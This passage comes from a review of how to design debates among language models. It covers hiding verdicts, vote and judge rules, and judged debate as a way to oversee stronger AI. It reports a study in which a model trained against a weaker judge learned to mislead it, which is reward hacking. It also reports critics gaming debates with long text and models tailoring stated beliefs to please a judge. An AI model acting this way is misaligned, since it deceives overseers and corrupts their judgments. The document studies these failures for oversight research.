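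The second step removes C's explanation of the chest pain and its request for an urgent scan. A and B may be able to work these out, but a weaker model might not.

The third step removes C's judgement of how much each finding matters. C thought the swollen calf was important, but it has no more weight in the list than the X-ray. The rewriting also adds claims that C never made, such as the possible muscle injury, and these could be wrong. The result is close to forwarding facts with a short interpretation of each.

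Withholding the verdict suits questions on which readers must weigh evidence, but not calculations or proofs, whose last step is the answer. Deleting the answer to the gem problem, 595, would also mean deleting the sum that produced it. Since a reader can check a calculation, it makes more sense to send all of it.

Software can do the first step by itself, but the other two require a model that understands the text. The simplest approach is probably to have C record its verdict privately and then write a separate message for its peers. The prompt could ask C to list the relevant findings and explain how each bears on every option, without ranking them.

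### When the argument gives the answer away

A stripped message leaks if a reader can still tell which answer its author chose. Another debate in *When Identity Skews Debate* concerns the first drug to give a young woman with a mild fever and a dry cough. One copy chose amoxicillin, although the right answer was erythromycin. Without its final line, the copy's message would still include a sentence calling amoxicillin the most appropriate treatment. If that sentence were deleted too, the message would still rule out the main alternative by claiming that erythromycin is for infections that are less likely in this case.

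A designer could measure leakage as follows:

1. Collect about 200 stripped messages, along with the verdicts their authors recorded.
2. Give a fresh model, which takes no part in the debate, each question with its options and the stripped message. Ask which option the author chose.
3. Ask the fresh model to make the same guess from the question and options alone.
4. Compare the two hit rates with each other and with chance.

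A capable fresh model can guess the verdict more often than chance (33% with three options) without reading the message, by solving the question and assuming that the author did too. If it guesses 60% of the verdicts correctly without the messages and 85% with them, the messages add 25 percentage points. With 200 messages, the 60% has a margin of error of about seven points, so a small difference could be chance. Messages whose authors were wrong are especially informative, because solving the question would lead the model to a different answer from the author's.

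Readers can sometimes infer the verdict from the facts alone, so a high hit rate does not always mean that the stripping failed. The flight and the swollen calf suggest a clot however neutrally C describes them. Repeating the test with only the facts from each message can show how much of the leakage comes from the author's wording. If the hit rate is 80% with the facts and 85% with the stripped messages, little of the leakage comes from the wording. If it is 62% with the facts, most of it does, and a stricter rewrite might help. When readers can infer nearly every verdict, they can also count how many peers support each answer, so hiding the verdicts achieves very little.

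### Removing names and ownership labels

Messages can also hide who wrote them. The anonymous prompt in *When Identity Skews Debate* lists the model's own last response and its peers' last responses as numbered opinions in random order, so that an opinion's position doesn't reveal its author.

Ownership labels change how much weight a model gives an argument, but removing them left accuracy largely unchanged in tests of three models on four benchmarks. The paper's mathematical explanation is that if all the copies are equally likely to be right, giving more weight to one copy's answer does not favour the right answer on average. Anonymity therefore removes an irrelevant influence without giving the models any new evidence.

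Names could be useful if they identified a better-informed peer. In one test, copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated medical questions in different roles. Removing the role labels made them a third less likely to adopt the answer of either the "doctor" or the general assistant. But both roles scored about 80% when answering alone, so the "doctor" label did not identify a better-informed peer.

Hiding verdicts can accidentally undo this anonymity. If a model sees its own response with the verdict and its peers' responses without one, it can tell which response is its own. To prevent this, the software should strip every response in the same way, including the model's own.

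### Choosing which messages to pass on

Even without verdicts, five messages that make the same argument will show a reader which view is popular. The software can reduce this effect by passing on only some of them. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model chose the responses that differed most from one another and from the majority answer. It returned only the numbers identifying the models that wrote them, and the software passed on those responses unedited.

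When four copies of a small model debated, this method raised average accuracy over six test sets by 2.1 to 9.7 percentage points compared with ordinary debate, depending on the model. It beat a vote among first answers by 1.1 to 5.9 points, though this comparison somewhat favors the method because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two debate rounds. The selection reduced the number of messages by 6% to 32%.

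The method left verdicts visible. Each copy also saw the previous round's majority answer and an uncertainty score for each response, so the gains did not come from selection alone. A designer could instead have the software use the stored verdicts to choose messages without showing readers those verdicts.

A simpler rule keeps one response for each distinct answer. In tests on arithmetic and formal logic with two models, this scored about two to six points below the full method, although each version had only three runs. When two responses give the same answer, the rule discards one of them even if their arguments differ.

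Nguyen and colleagues also found that arithmetic accuracy fell when the selecting model returned the text of the chosen responses instead of numbers identifying who wrote them. It fell from 74.7% to 57.0% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 79.7% to 74.0% with Qwen2.5-3B. They attribute this to inconsistent formatting and lost information. Larger models may copy text more reliably, but this result is a good reason to keep the original responses when stripping verdicts and to check any rewritten versions against them.

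Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a small network to choose which peers each model reads, based on how similar the models' reasoning and conclusions were. They report higher accuracy with less text. Training the network requires questions with known answers, because its reward depends on whether the debate reaches the correct answer.

### Asking for replies to specific claims

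Models can also respond to particular points in one another's reasoning. Bao and colleagues added a step to ordinary debate in which each copy of the model wrote a separate reply to every other copy. Each copy then read the full responses and the replies addressed to it, and revised its answer.

The experiment tested four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B over five rounds. AIME consists of competition mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. In two control versions, the copies wrote the same number of extra comments, but in one they commented on the group's answers in general, and in the other each copy commented on its own answers. The table shows the individual accuracy of the copies after the last round.

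| Test | Ordinary debate | General comments | Comments on own answer | Replies to specific peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 29.8% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 54.1% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 77.9% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 79.3% |

The replies therefore helped more than the extra computation alone. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points when the copies were simply told to evaluate their peers' answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions.

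Replies also helped copies with right answers keep them. In ordinary debate on AIME, copies with wrong answers corrected them at 0.85 times the rate at which copies with right answers abandoned theirs. With replies, this ratio rose to 1.96. When only one of the four copies was right, at least one other adopted its answer in the next round 55% of the time, up from 25%. Both figures also rose on the other two tests, but the ratio rose much less.

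Four copies must write 12 replies before each revision, so a full debate takes 68 model calls instead of 20. Bao and colleagues compared their method with other debates but not with a vote among 68 independent answers, which might do as well or better.

The copies could still see every final answer, so the experiment does not show how replies would work without verdicts. In the chest-pain case, C could tell A that a slight fever also occurs with a clot in the lung and so does not favour pneumonia. This hints at C's view, but A can judge the claim without knowing C's diagnosis.

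A model may not use a good criticism it receives. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems built from copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a reviewer sent criticism to the copy solving the problem. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
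| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The reviewer was better at finding errors, but the solver usually kept its answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism lowered accuracy. The solver was somewhat more likely to act on criticism placed in its working text than in a separate advice field. The systems differed in several other ways, including the need for unanimous approval, so these results cannot isolate the effect of placement. They still suggest putting each reply next to the reasoning it concerns and checking whether the next answer changes.

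### What instructions against conformity cost

If the verdicts remain visible or leak, a designer may want to add an instruction such as "do not change your mind easily". Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the benefit and drawback of similar instructions. They put questions to each of 23 open models on its own, then asked again after telling the model that four other assistants agreed on a different answer.

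The four assistants were wrong whenever a model had been right alone, and resistance is the share of these cases in which the model kept its answer. The assistants were right whenever the model had been wrong alone, and receptivity is the share of these cases in which the model adopted their answer. On MMLU, with no added instruction, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%.

| Added instruction | Change in resistance (points) | Change in receptivity (points) | Break-even share |
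|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 | 53% |
| Act as an independent expert who does not defer to agreement | +4.5 | −9.5 | 68% |
| Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | 66% |
| Change only for a specific reason why the others are right | +4.9 | −10.7 | 69% |

Each instruction protected some right answers but blocked a larger share of corrections, and the same happened on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a wrong group and a right group look the same when both only state an answer. An instruction can make the model less likely to adopt the group's answer, but it adds no information about whether that answer is wrong.

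The last column shows how often the model must be right for the instruction to pay off. Suppose that whenever the model and the group disagree, one of them is right, and that the model is right in a share *q* of cases. If an instruction raises resistance by *r* points and lowers receptivity by *l* points, accuracy changes by

*qr* − (1 − *q*)*l*

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *l*/(*r* + *l*). For the instruction to reconsider, that threshold is 15.3 / (7.9 + 15.3), or 66%.

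A model that disagrees with four peers is unlikely to be right that often. If each of the five models were right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors were independent, a lone dissenter would be right only about 7% of the time. Shared errors or private information could raise that figure, but favouring the dissenter in the instruction would still need a strong justification.

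In the chest-pain case, telling every model not to change its answer easily might help C keep the right diagnosis. But it would also make A and B less likely to give up the wrong one, and they would still outvote C.

Asking the models to work through the question step by step before answering was more promising. On MMLU subjects whose answers can be derived, such as mathematics and formal logic, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on subjects that depend mainly on recall, where Hussain and Nielbo place professional medicine. They sorted the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way. On GPQA, where the models often could not complete the derivation, step-by-step reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0.

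The experiment also suggests a limit to selecting messages for disagreement. When one of the four assistants gave the right answer, the models adopted the group's wrong answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when all four gave the same wrong answer. When the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, resistance rose by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The assistants in these tests gave no arguments, so the size of the trade-off may differ when messages contain evidence that a model can assess. A designer who wants to discourage conformity should therefore test the instruction with the actual messages, including cases where the peers are right.

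## Turning the exchange into a decision

Models can keep their verdicts hidden during a discussion, but the group has to produce a single verdict at the end. The software can count the private answers it stored before the exchange, ask every model for a new answer afterwards and count those, continue the discussion until all the models agree, or let a judge choose.

These methods can give different answers in the chest-pain case. A and B first answered pneumonia, so a vote on the stored answers gives pneumonia. A vote after the exchange gives pulmonary embolism if C's argument has led A or B to switch. If the group must agree, either A and B both have to switch or C does. A judge that reads C's argument can choose pulmonary embolism even if A and B keep their original answers.

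If the models have exchanged messages without verdicts, the software should ask for their final answers privately and at the same time, as it did in the first round. Otherwise the first verdict to appear could sway the other models just before the count.

### Voting before or after a debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared votes taken before and after debate on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to common sense. Each debate was between five copies of a small open model. The table shows average accuracy.

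| Decision | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's loss after two rounds of debate came entirely from arithmetic, where the first vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Du and colleagues had found that debate beat a vote on arithmetic with GPT-3.5, so the result depends on the model and the set-up. On Qwen's other six sets, the first vote averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate 73.4%, but five rounds did worse than the first vote even without arithmetic. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gained nothing from debate on the two sets it answered.

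### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and his co-authors explain these results with the mathematical model that Zhu and colleagues later extended to include confidence. Each member of the group spreads units of belief over the possible answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to the units it holds. The member then reads the group's answers, adds one unit to an answer each time it appears, and picks again.

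Suppose five members each start with six units of belief on the right answer and four on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five first answers will be right. A member that reads all five, including its own, and adds one unit for each will then have an average of 6 + 3 = 9 units out of 15 on the right answer, which is still 60%. Its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers are right, and falls to 6/15, or 40%, if all five are wrong.

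In general, a member with *S* units of belief and a chance *p* of being right reads *n* answers from a group whose average chance of being right is also *p*. Its expected belief in the right answer is then

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. In the experiments, the copies' average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

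The theorem applies to each member's accuracy, but the group's vote can still get worse. In the example, a vote on five independent first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, the vote is right about 67.5% of the time, because the members have all read the same five answers and their beliefs rise and fall together.

The proof makes two strong assumptions. A member's belief must equal the average belief of those it reads, and members must respond only to how many peers gave each answer. An argument therefore has no more effect than the verdict attached to it, so the theorem in effect describes an exchange of verdicts alone. Debate can do better if members respond to arguments in a way that favours the truth.

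### How debate can beat a vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, extend the model by letting members add belief for evidence as well as for each peer's answer. This raises belief in the right answer only if that answer's share of the added belief exceeds its existing share. A group that already gives the right answer 60% of its belief needs evidence that favours it more than 60% of the time. If the group gives it only 20%, weaker evidence is enough to raise that share but may not make the right answer win. If a wrong answer has two more supporters than the right one and the models initially favoured neither, the evidence for the right answer must outweigh the evidence for the wrong one by more than the belief that two supporters would add.

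*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar condition for a model's private critique of what it has read, and trains models so that their critiques favour the truth. Weighting answers by confidence, as Zhu and colleagues do, is another way to break the balance. Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains that this proof is consistent with the martingale theorem, because it models debate as inference about hidden concepts and adds its own conditions.

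Choi and colleagues measured how much a bias towards the truth could improve debate. Whenever a copy of Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, the software kept that answer for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This method requires knowing the answers, so they also tried two substitutes that don't. In one, copies kept any answer that matched the majority; in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both scored about 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from a plain vote on the first answers.

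Zhao and colleagues also give an exact formula for how much a final decision gains over a vote on the first answers:

gain = *hr* + *mi* − *vl*

Here *v* is the share of questions the vote gets right, *h* the share it gets wrong although at least one model gave the right answer, and *m* the share that no model answered correctly. The final decision corrects a fraction *r* of the questions in *h* and a fraction *i* of those in *m*, but changes a fraction *l* of those in *v* from right to wrong.

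When a vote is usually right, spoiling even a small share of its right answers can cancel out many corrections. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, a minority has the right answer on 15%, and nobody has it on the other 15%. If the exchange corrects 40% of the minority cases and 5% of the cases where nobody was right, it adds 6.75 percentage points. If it also makes 5% of the vote's right answers wrong, it loses 3.5 points, for a net gain of 3.25. At 10%, it would lose 7 points and leave the group slightly less accurate than the vote alone.

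In their experiments, debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that difference came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained little or nothing from debate.

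### Requiring the models to agree

A designer can also make the models keep talking until they reach a consensus. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared consensus, voting and a judge in discussions between Llama 3 models. Consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting and a judge worked better on logic questions. This is surprising because, in experiments, discussion helps people most with puzzles whose answers they can prove. Longer discussions lowered accuracy, so a consensus rule may do harm if it keeps the models talking.

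Models often agree quickly. Ji and colleagues tested five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four arrangements that determined which copies read which others. Discussion stopped when all the copies agreed or when one answer had enough support from confident copies. Between 90% and 95% of runs ended after one round. When every group had to complete six rounds, they used 33 to 49 times as much text as a single answer, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

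If a designer wants consensus, the software should limit the number of rounds and fall back on a vote if the models still disagree at the end. It should also record the disagreement, which a forced agreement would hide. A doctor who learns that two models favoured pneumonia and one favoured a pulmonary embolism has a reason to order a scan.

In a vote, models can approve several answers, rank them, or divide points among them, as they did in earlier work that Kaesberg describes. The order in which the answers appeared influenced the models' choices, so the software should shuffle it for each voter.

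### Adding a judge's ranking to the vote

A vote doesn't account for the quality of the arguments, and a judge's choice of one favourite doesn't reflect how many models reached the same answer independently. Ji and colleagues combined the two methods. Their software collected eight responses to a question, removed the chosen answers and gave the rationales to a judge in random order. After the judge ranked the rationales from best to worst, the software restored the answers and added up the weights of the responses supporting each one.

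With *k* responses, the response in position *i*, counting from 0, has the weight

(*k* − *i*)^*t*

The designer chooses *t*. When *t* is 0, every response has a weight of 1 and the rule is an ordinary vote. When *t* is 2 and there are eight responses, the weights are the squares from 64 down to 1. Suppose five of eight responses to the chest-pain case say pneumonia and three say pulmonary embolism, and the judge ranks them as follows.

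| Judge's rank | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | 64 |
| 2 | Pneumonia | 49 |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | 36 |
| 4 | Pulmonary embolism | 25 |
| 5 | Pneumonia | 16 |
| 6 | Pneumonia | 9 |
| 7 | Pneumonia | 4 |
| 8 | Pneumonia | 1 |

Pulmonary embolism wins 125 to 79, although fewer responses support it. If the judge had ranked the same three responses second, third and fifth, pulmonary embolism would have lost 101 to 103. At *t* = 5, the top-ranked response outweighs the other seven combined, so its answer always wins.

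Ji and colleagues applied these rules to 81,390 stored sets of eight responses, covering 16,278 questions from five tests. Because the responses stayed the same, only the method of choosing could change the result.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response at random | 42.53% |
| Ordinary vote | 63.82% |
| Vote weighted by rank, *t* from 2 to 4 | 70.82% to 70.95% |
| Judge's favourite | 69.04% |

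The combined rule beat the vote by about seven points, and the exact value of *t* made little difference. The procedure also keeps the number of supporters from influencing the judge directly, unless the rationales reveal the answers.

The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. To vary the responses, each prompt asked the model to consider a different answer option, which may have weakened the vote by spreading the responses over more answers. When the model Mimo answered with extended reasoning off, a vote among 16 responses was right only 20.3% of the time, while the judge's choice was right 57.7% of the time. With reasoning on, the figures were 61.8% and 64.8%.

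### When the judge's ranking fails

Ji and colleagues found that the judge was least reliable when the model rarely found the right answer. When right answers were rarest, the judge tended to rank wrong ones above them. It reached half of its eventual advantage over guessing only once about 15% of the model's responses were right. The threshold was 29% for multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The judge probably finds it harder to spot a plausible wrong argument when the question is difficult for it too.

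Even so, choosing the judge's favourite beat voting by 6.0 points on questions where at least one but fewer than an eighth of the responses were right, because a vote almost never picks such a rare answer. When more than five-eighths were right, following the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, because the judge sometimes rejected a correct majority answer.

The judge's advantage also shrank as the number of responses grew. Its top choice beat the vote by 13.5 points with two responses, but there was no reliable difference with 14 or 16. A designer can therefore either collect a few answers and use a judge, or collect many and take a vote. The choice should depend on a trial with the same models and kind of question.

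### Picking the best draft without a discussion

A judge can also pick directly from the first answers. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) had five small models draft answers to 270 questions. In the simplest method, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the most elaborate, a separate model defended each draft in a structured debate before GPT-4o picked a winner. In the other two methods, the weaker GPT-4o mini ranked the drafts or scored them against a list of criteria.

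GPT-4o then compared the answers chosen by each method. Direct selection won 82.5% of the time, debate 13.8%, ranking 3.2% and scoring 0.6%. Debate used about 2.5 times as much text as direct selection.

These figures exaggerate the difference. GPT-4o both chose the answers in the simplest method and judged which method had won, so its judgments partly reflected its own preferences. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o in only 68.4% of cases. The questions had reference answers, so the share of correct answers would have been a fairer score. Still, the experiment is a good reason to include direct selection in any comparison, since that method needs no discussion.

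### Debates with assigned verdicts

In many judged debates, the designer assigns opposite verdicts to two models, and both state them openly. Since each answer has one advocate regardless of the evidence, the judge can't learn anything from the verdicts and has to rely on the arguments.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the original version, two models each state an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

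For example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate has narrowed the choice to one fact, so the judge doesn't have to compare every feature of the two places.

The same narrowing can settle questions far too large for the judge to work through alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains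 the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take impractically long.

Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only four or six pixels. An honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest player won if the judge identified the right digit. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and defend it. In the other, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

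| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, false digit not fixed | Debate, false digit fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Stating the verdict openly helped the judge in this experiment, because the liar couldn't switch to a different falsehood when the pixels began to contradict the first one. In multi-agent debate, by contrast, agents often copy a verdict they can see. But the experiment provides little evidence about arguments in words, because its players were search programs that could reveal only real pixels.

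### Judges who know less than the debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates between language models about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions.

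| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one the judge was most likely to prefer, according to a separate model. This made judges of debates more accurate, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but it made judges of consultancies less accurate.

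Part of the benefit came from the quotes, which gave the judge facts it lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and varied the strength of the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat a judge working alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but gave little or no advantage over a lone judge on the other tasks. This matches the results for multi-agent debate, which also helps most when the models start with different information.

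### When a judge benefits from debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help, using code and logic problems whose answers software can check. The model criticizing an answer must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of simply accepting it. In the pairings where debate failed, the judges checked much less after seeing a critique. Where debate helped, one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. A designer could therefore start with an answer, one critique and a judge.

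In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. This is a clear improvement, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected by chance with two options.

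Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. A weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges helped significantly. When panels of similar model judges discussed a debate, minorities gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

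A less adversarial exchange may suit weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that stronger judges can learn from the conflict. The evidence comes from one pair of advisers.

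Judged debate can also help train a model when nobody has the right answers. The risk in such training is reward hacking, in which the model learns to win the judge's approval without solving the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to mislead the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held through much more training. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right.

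### Debating probabilities

A dishonest debater can also hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take more time than either has. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he loses any debate in which he has to point to the mistake.

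*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job to deal with this problem. Alice, the prover, still divides the argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks one claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. The debate ends with a person judging a claim that is small enough to check. Alice gains points only if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's errors.

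If exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is only ten points too low. If she splits that claim into ten more in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice can therefore gain very little by hiding the mistake, and Bob no longer has to find it.

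The drawback is that Bob can also defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if she can find a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. An argument that follows the majority of studies, when two-thirds of them agree, has a ρ of 4, so it tolerates more doubt about each part. If a true claim has no stable argument, the procedure rejects it.

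This is the most direct use of probabilities in judged debate, but so far it is a theoretical result. The July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so each step can include only a few claims. Language models' overconfidence could also undermine the method.

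### What the judge should know about the debaters

Besides the debaters' arguments, the software could show the judge which answer each debater privately prefers or how confident it is. In the experiments on stories and on the nine tasks, the judge did not see the debaters' private reasoning.

Knowing the models' private opinions might help a judge, because sincerity affects persuasion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recorded four models' opinions on 145 moral and other contested questions before they debated. The models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as better written, especially in clarity and relevance, so writing quality is a poor guide to what a model believes.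 The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether knowing the models' opinions would make a judge more accurate.

There are also reasons to keep these opinions hidden. If both debaters are copies of one model, they will usually prefer the same answer, and a judge that sees their shared preference may adopt it and ignore the debate. Models may also adapt their stated opinions to the judge. In the same study, models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described personality over the one they believed.

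The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge benefits more from hearing opposing arguments than from hearing a sincere one. When a single consultant chose which answer to defend, the judge was as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When a debater chose its side and faced an opponent, the judge was slightly worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

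Confidence is easier to use when it applies to one point at a time. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters who combine several pieces of weak evidence state how confident they are in each. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. In the chest-pain case, C could say that a swollen calf moderately favours a clot, and A could dispute "moderately". If C gave only a figure of 80% for the whole diagnosis, A would have nothing so specific to challenge. Irving and colleagues expected people to find such debates hard to judge and wanted experiments before anyone relied on them.

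If the designer also wants to use the models' private answers, the software can add them after the judge has ranked the arguments, as in the rule Ji and colleagues tested. It could add corrected confidence scores at the same point.

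## Testing whether the exchange helped

A group of models may answer better after an exchange for reasons unrelated to the messages. Voting can be more accurate with more attempts, and a model that reconsiders its answer may find a mistake without help. To learn what the messages contributed, a designer also has to run the same questions through simpler procedures, and count both the wrong answers that the exchange corrected and the right answers that it made wrong.

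### Six runs to compare

| Run | What the models do | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One model answers once. | The starting point |
| Vote of equal cost | Models answer separately, as many times as the cost of the full exchange allows, and the software takes a vote. | Against the single model: the value of more attempts |
| Reflection control | Each model rereads its own first answer and answers again, as often as in the exchange. | Against a vote on the first answers: the value of reconsidering |
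| Verdicts only | Each model also reads its peers' verdicts. | Against the reflection control: the effect of the verdicts |
| Reasons only | Each model also reads its peers' reasons, with the verdicts removed. | Against the reflection control: the effect of the reasons, and of any verdict they give away |
| Verdicts and reasons | Each model also reads both. | Against verdicts only: what reasons add. Against reasons only: what stated verdicts add |

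The last four runs should start from the same stored first answers and end with the same decision rule, so that luck in the first round can't favour one of them. The single-model run should use the same model as the group. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a panel of models did far better than a small single model on one dataset but slightly worse than a single reasoning model. The best run's result will also be partly due to luck, so the designer should confirm it on new questions.

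Whether to use the exchange depends mainly on how it compares with a vote that uses the same number of responses. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this comparison on 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three copies of a model each gave a first answer and then debated for two more rounds, producing nine responses in total. The vote used nine separate answers.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
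|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on the last three tests, but it did not reliably beat the vote on any of them, and on CommonsenseQA it did worse. A designer who compared debate only with a single answer would have credited the exchange with a gain that came from sampling more answers.

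Even this comparison favoured debate. The debating copies wrote about as much text as the nine voters, but they also read one another's responses, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, exchanging reasons among five copies used as many tokens as ten first answers, so a vote using the same number of tokens would have ten voters, not five. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched token budgets in 980 comparisons. The vote equalled or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was reliably ahead in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared with large budgets, because reading took up a smaller share of the tokens.

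When the models hold different facts, the fairer rival is one model with every fact, as in the equal-budget tests by He and colleagues.

### What the verdicts-only run measures

Even if models abandon right answers more often in the verdicts-only run than in the reflection control, they may not be deferring to their peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether a peer is necessary. They asked six small open models a question, inserted some text, and asked again. The table covers cases where the first answer was right.

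| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
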